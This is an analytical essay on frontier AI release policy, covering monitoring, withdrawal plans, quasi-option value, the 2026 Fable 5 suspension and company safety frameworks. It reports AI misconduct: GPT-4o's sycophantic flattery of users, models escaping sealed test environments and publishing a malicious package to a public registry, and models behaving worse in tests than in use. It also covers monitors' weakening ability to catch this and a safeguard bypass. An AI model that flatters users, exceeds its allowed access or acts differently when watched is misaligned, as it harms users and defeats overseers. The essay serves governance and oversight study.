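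Starting with strict safeguards and relaxing them as evidence comes in is a reasonable form of disciplined risk-taking, and a precautionary developer could accept the same sequence. But while Anthropic can count the sessions its safeguards interrupt, nobody can count the attacks they prevent, so a developer under pressure from annoyed customers will find it easier to justify loosening a safeguard than keeping it. Fixing a trigger level in advance helps here too, if the developer also specifies what evidence would allow the safeguards to be loosened.

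Users could see these fallbacks, but Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also had a hidden limit on how much it would help users develop other frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that this limit affected about 0.03% of traffic, and first defended it as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. It later made the limit visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Hidden restrictions make outside monitoring less reliable, because a researcher who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model is incapable or the developer has limited it. They also prevent the public debate that Giddens wanted, even when they affect few people.

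Monitoring also reduces privacy somewhat. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised to use the data only for safety, log every time a person looked at it, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

### Faults that developers found late

Monitoring worked fairly quickly when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the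 tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

Users' approval was a poor signal for detecting sycophancy, because people tend to like flattery, and a more flattering update was likely to look better in the trial. Approval may also have helped cause the sycophancy. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this helped weaken the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

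OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The fault took about three days to identify and five to remove. OpenAI later promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the quantitative results are good.

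A precautionary developer would rightly have acted on the testers' doubts. But if OpenAI had held the update back, nobody could have shown that the delay had prevented any harm, which is Giddens's scaremongering dilemma on a small scale. The episode supports disciplined risk-taking fairly well, because OpenAI was monitoring the model and could reverse the change. However, five days may have been too slow for someone who acted on an impulse with the model's encouragement.

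Anthropic took much longer to find four incidents in its own tests in 2026. In each, a model was supposed to break into a fictional target inside a sealed environment and had been told that it had no internet access. A set-up mistake had left the connection open, and the models entered the systems of real organisations. In the most serious case, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software registry, and the package ran on 15 outside machines. The registry's security systems removed it within about an hour, before Anthropic knew about it.

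Anthropic decided to review its records after a competitor, OpenAI, disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next. The earliest dated from April, about three months before. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

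The fourth incident occurred in January and took about seven months to find. It was missing from the 141,006 test runs in the July review because the automated search that collected them had overlooked some runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

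These delays affect what a developer can infer from having noticed no incidents. For months Anthropic had noticed no incidents of this kind, although several had already happened. The three incidents found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A perfect reviewer who read 10,000 of those runs, picked at random, would still have missed all six about 64% of the time. Anthropic kept these records long enough to go back to them. If similar incidents had occurred in customers' sessions on a model whose session records are deleted after 30 days, a review three months later would probably have found nothing.

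The incidents are a problem for both approaches. They happened in the kind of tests a precautionary developer would run to gather its proof, and the models ran without the public version's safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. Gathering evidence was itself risky, and somebody should have been monitoring it. The incidents offer little reassurance to a disciplined risk-taker either, because Anthropic kept records of the runs but nobody read them closely enough. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to step in.

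Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' aims, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. In September, after a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Giddens's requirements would favour publishing early and correcting the account later, though the first version would have been better with fewer conclusions.

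Monitoring works better when a deployment is small and watched from the start. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. The group of users was small enough to watch, and the monitoring relied less on their good intentions because it tracked what the model did.

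### Models that are harder to watch

Both tests and monitoring may become less informative as models improve. Models are getting better at recognising tests, a problem that OpenAI's simulation partly avoids. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations, but it recognised traditional tests almost every time.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the test changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. A test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, and a precautionary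 developer that relied on it might withhold a model that would have behaved acceptably. Other tests might make a model look safer than it is, because the direction of the error seems to depend on the purpose the model attributes to the test.

Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems but has its own weakness. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers now commonly use one AI model to check another's actions and written reasoning (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make such checks possible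 are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

This matters most for harm that a model does on its own. If a person misuses a model, the developer can still examine the requests and the outputs, but when the model itself misbehaves, its written reasoning may be the best evidence of why. OpenAI's simulation also relies on that reasoning to detect some kinds of failure. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the main 2026 incidents and found that those that could block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably, but a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case.

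Declining monitorability weakens the case for disciplined risk-taking more than the case for strong precaution. Disciplined risk-taking justifies early release on the promise that the developer will see trouble in time, and that promise becomes less credible as the monitors get worse. Under strong precaution, the developer can keep access closed until it finds better evidence. This is consistent but may mean waiting a very long time, since unreliable tests also weaken the proof required for release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to expose faults, and acknowledges that each falls short. Combining them helps most if they fail for different reasons, but a model that recognises tests and also reasons less openly could weaken several of them at once.

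A developer can at least measure the decline by replaying known incidents to its monitors, as Anthropic did, and recording the share they catch. If that share falls from 90% to 45%, the developer needs twice as many sessions without an alert to support the same claim about safety. A monitoring plan could therefore require the developer to narrow what the model may do unsupervised if the share drops below a level fixed before release, even when no one has reported any harm.

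## Planning for withdrawal before release

Monitoring helps only if the developer can still act on the results. The risk a developer should accept at release therefore depends on how much of the release it could reverse, how quickly, and what would be lost by doing so. Giddens's Brent Spar example suggests working this out before release.

### What a developer can undo

| What has happened | What the developer can still do | What it cannot undo |
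|---|---|---|
| Customers are using a hosted model | End access for everyone or for some customers | Whatever they have already done with the model |
| Safeguards have proved too weak | Tighten them | Harmful answers the model has already given |
| An update has made the model worse | Restore the earlier version | Decisions that users made on the faulty version's advice |
| Someone has copied the weights | Ask websites to delete the files | Private copies, including altered ones |
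| A user has learned how to exploit a software flaw | Help the software's maker to fix it | The user's knowledge |
| A criminal has completed an attack | Help the victim to recover | The theft of data, and any injuries or deaths |
| Businesses have come to depend on the model | Offer a substitute | The time and money they spend on switching |

In the first three rows, the developer can stop further harm by itself because it controls access to the model. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day once it began. In the other four rows, the developer needs other people's help, and some of the loss is permanent.

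Permanent effects differ in how long they stay dangerous. A criminal who learns of a flaw in a web browser cannot be made to forget it, but the knowledge loses most of its value once people install a patch. The human body cannot be patched in this way, so knowledge of how to make a disease more dangerous could remain useful to an attacker for much longer.

Users come to depend more on a model over time. A business that has used a new model for three days can go back to the old one fairly easily, but after two years it may have rebuilt its products around the new one. Withdrawing a model is therefore easiest soon after launch, when the developer knows the least about it.

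### A plan for ending access

A withdrawal plan can start with a list of the effects that would remain after the developer switched the model off. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, the list might include flaws that attackers had already used it to find, data they had stolen and rival models trained on its outputs. The list should also cover the effects of the withdrawal itself, since defenders would lose the model too.

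The developer then estimates how much harm would occur before the withdrawal took effect. If harm builds up steadily,

harm before withdrawal = harm per day × (days to notice + days to decide + days to switch off)

Suppose that criminals use a model for 20 successful break-ins a day, and that the developer takes three days to notice, one to decide and one to switch the model off. The criminals would complete 100 break-ins in those five days, and withdrawing the model a day sooner would prevent 20 of them. If the number instead doubled daily, from 20 on the first day to 320 on the fifth, the total would be 620, and withdrawing a day sooner would prevent more than half of them. Faster withdrawal therefore prevents much more harm when the harm spreads, though some harms could spread too fast for any realistic withdrawal to contain.

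A rehearsal would test these estimates. The developer could switch the model off for its own staff, or for customers who had agreed to take part, and time each step. The rehearsal should include any cloud companies that offer the model to their own customers, and should cover partial withdrawals by feature, country or type of customer. A developer that can only withdraw the model entirely will hesitate to do so over a limited problem, and will do unnecessary damage if it goes ahead.

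Users also need a fallback, and an older model may not be enough by itself. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig for companies that lost those models, advised them to find every internal tool and customer product that used either one, including any that might have adopted the newest model automatically. It also advised them to check their promises to customers, their data-handling rules and any regulations that required a fresh review before switching to a substitute. A developer can shorten this process by naming the substitute before launch and letting customers test their products on it.

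A precautionary developer would want to rehearse its withdrawal plan successfully before releasing any model. A disciplined risk-taker needs the plan at least as much, because being able to withdraw a model is a large part of the case for releasing it early.

### What waiting is worth

Quasi-option value is the value of the information that someone gains by delaying an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with a forest that people can turn into farmland now or later. They know fairly well what the farm would earn, but not whether the forest contains something valuable, such as useful genetic material. If they clear the forest now, they cannot act on what they learn later. A conventional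 cost-benefit study compares only the expected results of committing to either use now, so it makes clearing the forest look better than it is.

Releasing a model can be irreversible in the same way. In an invented example, a developer thinks that its new model is harmless with probability 0.8 and harmful with probability 0.2. A harmless model is worth 10 to society in each of two periods. A harmful one has no benefits and does 50 of harm in total if nobody can withdraw it, whichever period it comes out in. Never releasing the model is worth 0. The expected value of an irrevocable release now is

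0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6

This is better than never releasing the model. But suppose the developer could wait one period and learn for certain whether the model was harmful. It would then release only a harmless model, and society would get one period of benefit:

0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting yields 2 more than the developer's best option without waiting, which yields 6. This difference is the quasi-option value as the OECD defines it.

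The result changes if the developer can release the model now, learn the truth from its use in the first period and withdraw it if necessary. If h is the harm done before withdrawal, the expected value is

0.8 × 20 − 0.2h = 16 − 0.2h

Release is better than waiting whenever h is below 40. If withdrawal prevents most of the harm, so that h is 10, release is worth 14. If withdrawal comes so late that h is 45, release is worth only 7, and the developer should wait.

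All of this assumes that the developer learns something by waiting. Otherwise, as Fisher (1997) pointed out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, postponing a decision gains nothing. In the example, a developer that waited and learned nothing would face the same odds with one period left. Release would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the developer would withhold the model and end up with 0, which is worse than the 6 expected from even an irrevocable release at the start.

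If the developer can learn whether the model is harmful only from its use, a small trial may be the best choice. Suppose that a tenth of the customers get the model in the first period, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, and that the developer learns as much from them as from a full release. When h is 45, the trial is worth 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 4.5 = 7.9, which is better than the 7 from releasing to everyone and almost as good as the 8 from waiting when waiting shows whether the model is harmful.

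The example also makes the optimistic assumption that the developer always recognises a harmful model in time. Suppose the developer sometimes fails to, and the full harm follows. With h at 10, release still beats waiting if the developer recognises a harmful model in time more than 25% of the time. If the full harm is 500 instead of 50, that threshold rises to about 94%. No realistic monitoring would be reliable enough for harm that could end a civilisation, which supports Giddens's apparent exception for such risks.

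Quasi-option value has limits as a guide. Waiting can also do permanent damage, as the OECD notes about climate change, where warming continues while governments gather information. Similarly, a developer that waits may leave software flaws for attackers to find. The OECD also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than more ordinary problems, such as estimating the forests' value to the rest of the world. The values in the example, 10 and 50, would probably be just as hard to agree on for an AI model.

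Even so, the example helps explain why people who give a model the same chance of being harmful may disagree about releasing it. Precautionary waiting is better if much of the harm would come before withdrawal and the developer can learn what it needs without releasing the model. If withdrawal would prevent most of the harm and the developer can learn enough only from the model's use, the disciplined risk of an early release is better.

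### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launching it on 9 June 2026. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials on 11 June that it had found a way past some of the safeguards. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to do so but no details of the threat.

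Anthropic received a formal order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka noted that far fewer people would have lost access if Anthropic had collected users' nationalities. But doing so would have intruded considerably on their privacy to prepare for an order that few people expected.

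The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find.

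The published evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the technical point. Anthropic later reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, and she agreed. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that removing this ability would make it worse at fixing software.

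The government has given less detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that issued the controls, told Congress in July that they were based on an evaluation of the model's risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and said the rules did not require them to.

Many of the people who lost access had no connection with the suspected danger. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Britain's AI Security Institute lost both models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion's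 claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because a company that fell behind in such a fast-moving field could not catch up.

If Legion is right, withdrawing a model can do irreversible harm too. Its loss of Fable may have been expensive, but "existential" seems hard to justify. Legion had used the model for three days at most, any competitors that used it lost it at the same time, and they could all still use Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous public model. A company that had relied on Fable for two years would have had a stronger case.

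On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and these then went to Opus 4.8.

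Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to report significant bypasses quickly. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the return conditional on such commitments and kept the right to reimpose the controls. Foreign users got Fable back along with everyone else, but according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what had resolved the department's concerns about them.

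A smaller withdrawal might have been enough. Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 while it trained the classifier, and left Fable available for other work. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The smaller measure would also be preferable under weak precaution if it reduced the danger about as much, since users would have lost far less.

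Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to the whole industry. This is probably right if, as Anthropic believes, no developer can yet prevent every bypass. A withdrawal plan therefore has to distinguish minor bypasses from serious ones. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would have been more useful before the launch, because neither side yet had a decision to defend.

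Others criticised the government's actions. Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives its weights or code. Some European lawmakers took the order as evidence of an American "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who faulted Anthropic for repeatedly describing its product as a munition and thought it should have expected a government to believe that description.

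The episode confirms that a developer can switch off a hosted model within hours and restore it weeks later with tighter safeguards. It is much weaker evidence on whether withdrawal comes soon enough, because neither side has pointed to an attack that happened before the shutdown or that the shutdown prevented. About a day passed between Amazon's warning and the shutdown. Anthropic carried out the order in less than five hours, and the rest of the time was spent deciding what to do. If the bypass had been more serious, most of the damage might have happened during that delay.

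### Weights that nobody can recall

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, an order three days later could have stopped the company from distributing more copies but could not have recalled the existing ones. Moussouris said that American export controls cannot restrict foreign open-weight models, many of which she expected to match Fable and Mythos within months. Once equally capable weights are public, withdrawing a hosted model does little to stop a determined attacker, who can use the open model instead.

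Users also benefit when a model cannot be recalled, which gives them a further reason to choose open weights. Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could have switched off a model that Legion ran on its own machines.

The Republican chairs of two House committees said in a report published on 20 November 2026 that American companies have been adopting Chinese open models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, 2026). Examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

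The warning that removal could take years is mainly about dependence. A government could not delete every copy of a model, but it could order companies to stop using it. The companies would then have to find and replace it in each of their products. The chairs have a reasonable precautionary argument for acting before that dependence grows, and limiting the ban to sensitive uses makes it less burdensome. But slow removal does not by itself show that the models are dangerous. Users of open weights can also keep a model running while they prepare a replacement, whereas Fable's users had a few hours.

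In the worked example, a hosted release with h at 10 was worth 14, while an irrevocable release was worth 6. Suppose that publishing the weights makes a harmless model worth an extra b in each period. The irrevocable release is then worth 6 + 1.6b, which exceeds 14 only if b is above 5, meaning that openness makes a harmless model more than 50% more useful.

The developer could also host the model in the first period and publish the weights in the second if the model proved harmless. This plan would be worth 14 + 0.8b, more than publishing at once unless openness more than doubles the model's value. A hosted trial cannot fully show what will happen after publication, because its users cannot strip out the safeguards or retrain the model freely. The developer would have to make and test such altered versions itself.

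### Discoveries that nobody can unpublish

A model can also produce knowledge that is dangerous to release. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing models they had not yet released. They had told the US government first, and their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and left out their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said that the weaknesses did not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

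Publishing the methods would have been as irreversible as publishing model weights. Anyone who understood them could have tried to use them against systems that still relied on the weaker cryptography, and neither company could have stopped them. Waiting gives other organisations time to replace that cryptography, and each replacement reduces the harm that disclosure could cause. Unlike quasi-option value, which comes only from learning, this benefit of delay exists even if nobody learns anything new.

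The companies can keep this option open only while nobody else makes the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Because of the announcement, anyone with a capable model also knows that there is something to find, but complete silence would have given other organisations less reason to hurry. Telling the government first and then warning the public, while withholding the methods, resembles a staged release in which no step can be reversed but the most dangerous one can be delayed.

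Releasing the models could also reveal the discovery, because a user might get one of them to find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. If those safeguards failed, switching off the model would prevent other users from obtaining an attack method, but anyone who already had one would still have it. For a discovery like this, h could be close to the full harm, and waiting is probably right as long as the discovery stays secret.

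## Deciding who answers for the outcome

A withdrawal plan can limit the harm from a bad release, but somebody still has to answer for the harm that remains. In his law lecture, Giddens said that with manufactured risk, responsibility can "neither easily be attributed nor assumed". For a frontier model, his concerns about responsibility and public debate become four questions: who decides on the release, whose evidence they rely on, who can object in time, and who pays if it causes harm.

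### How a release can leave nobody accountable

Suppose a developer releases a model and criminals use it to break into a hospital's network. The developer made the decision to release, but it points out that outside testers found no general way around its safeguards. The testers reply that they had two weeks and never approved the release. The developer had published the safety policy that the government required. The business whose account the criminals used knew nothing about the attack, and the hospital had left a known flaw unpatched. All of this may be true, yet the patients whose operations the hospital cancelled have nobody to hold responsible except the criminals, whom the police may never find.

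This is organised irresponsibility in Beck's sense. The developer had the power to decide but only part of the evidence, and the testers, who also had evidence, could not make the decision. The developer should therefore accept before release that it answers for the whole decision, including its choice to rely on somebody else's tests. The same applies to officials when they make the decision, so a government that orders a model offline, as the American government did with Fable 5, should answer for what users lose.

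Settling who pays is harder. Suppose a release would earn a developer $1 billion but has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the release is bad overall. But if the company could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, its expected loss is only $0.5 billion. The company would still expect to profit from the release, even if the law made it liable for all the damage.

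Insurance could give victims more money, but Ziosi and colleagues exclude such transfers from their account of mitigation because moving a loss to someone else does not reduce the harm. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control of AI models. Lawsuits may work well for harm that a company can afford to pay for, but for anything larger, someone has to restrain the developer before the harm occurs.

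### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

So far, that restraint has come mostly from the companies themselves. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, their policies on what protections different capabilities or risks require. When Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, twelve signatories had published one and six others had not.

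The study used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. A company scored lower if it said it "may" do something than if it said it "will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The study also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion.

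| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow much of what they need from banks or airlines. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model, but all of them scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero for internal audit. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". The frameworks therefore specify who decides more clearly than what would make that person refuse, and it is difficult to hold anyone to a limit when the company hasn't set one.

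The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company with good private practices and a thin framework would do badly, while one that broke detailed promises could do well. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. The criteria also check whether a process exists, not whether it works. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, put Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati company G42 write its third-placed framework. They also deliberately chose a demanding benchmark for a young industry, so a score of 18% does not mean a company manages only 18% of its risks.

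The finding about vague language is more secure because it concerns the documents. Vagueness may be sensible in a policy that a company uses to learn, since nobody yet knows which protections will work. But it is a serious fault if outsiders are supposed to use the same policy to hold the company to account.

### The pledge to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

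Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and stronger models came out before such studies finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

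Uncertainty about whether the threshold applied is a weak reason for dropping the pledge. Anthropic said that in unclear cases it had assumed the threshold did apply and added the safeguards, as a precautionary developer would. The uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments, but it did not prevent Anthropic from restraining itself.

A better reason is that the higher levels are impossible to meet, because a promise to wait for protections that nobody can build could become a promise to stop indefinitely. Anthropic could have defined those levels loosely enough to pass them, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. It could also have kept the pledge and stopped when the time came, but the main argument against that was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME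 that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised a roadmap of safety goals. It did not regard these goals as binding, but it would publicly grade itself on them. It also promised a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outside experts would review in certain circumstances. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July.

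Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. The criticism returned on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also said that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that safety researchers signed alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

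It is unfair to say the February change was made "quietly", because Anthropic published its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues cite the revision as evidence that a company can explain such changes openly, and contrast it with xAI and Google DeepMind, which had weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification. The statement is stronger on Anthropic's conflict of interest. The company's flotation raised more than $81 billion, so many more investors would now lose money if it paused. But the signatories could hardly agree on a remedy, since some want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up.

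Anthropic's defence on the pause, which it gave in February, is that one company cannot do alone what only the whole industry can do. This is a better answer to the complaint that Anthropic should have kept the pledge than to the complaint that it should never have made it. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it might be unable to achieve some later safeguards alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then. Anyone who trusted the company because of the pledge bore the risk that this help would not come.

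### When competitors can loosen the rules

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta make their restraint depend on their rivals. Google DeepMind's framework allows it to justify releasing a model because the model adds little risk to what competitors already offer. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Even before February, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small.

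That reasoning can be correct for each company and still produce a bad result. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models and an attacker needs only one. If any one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own release makes no difference, even though there would be no attack if all five withheld their models.

Standards can also slip over time. If every new model is allowed to be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, the tenth release could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original model, even if every company followed its rule.

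If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the public may face the same danger with weaker safeguards. A disciplined risk-taker has to compare the likely results of releasing and withholding a model, both of which depend on what competitors do. Strong precaution instead requires a developer to prove its own model safe, however reckless its competitors are.

A rule that depends on competitors can still be discipline if the company specifies in advance what a competitor would have to do, lets an outsider confirm that it has happened, and keeps some minimum safeguards whatever competitors do. Anthropic's earlier clause met part of this standard. It required the company to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act if it lowered its safeguards because of a rival. The new policy sets a minimum, which is the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others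 do. But if Anthropic alone judges when competition excuses it from the rest, the policy mostly describes its intentions. A board member used the image of a sailor tied to the mast to explain what Anthropic was giving up. Such a constraint is useful only if it holds when the company most wants to escape it, which is likely to be when a rival is ahead.

### Assessors inside the companies

A company's promises can be more credible if outsiders can see what it does. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, went further and argued that companies should not decide alone what is "safe enough". They objected that Google alone had set a danger threshold for its Gemini models, judged whether a model had crossed it and chosen the response. They wanted governments, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds, and doubted that industry bodies funded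 almost entirely by the developers could count as independent.

Recent arrangements give outsiders more access but less influence than that. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

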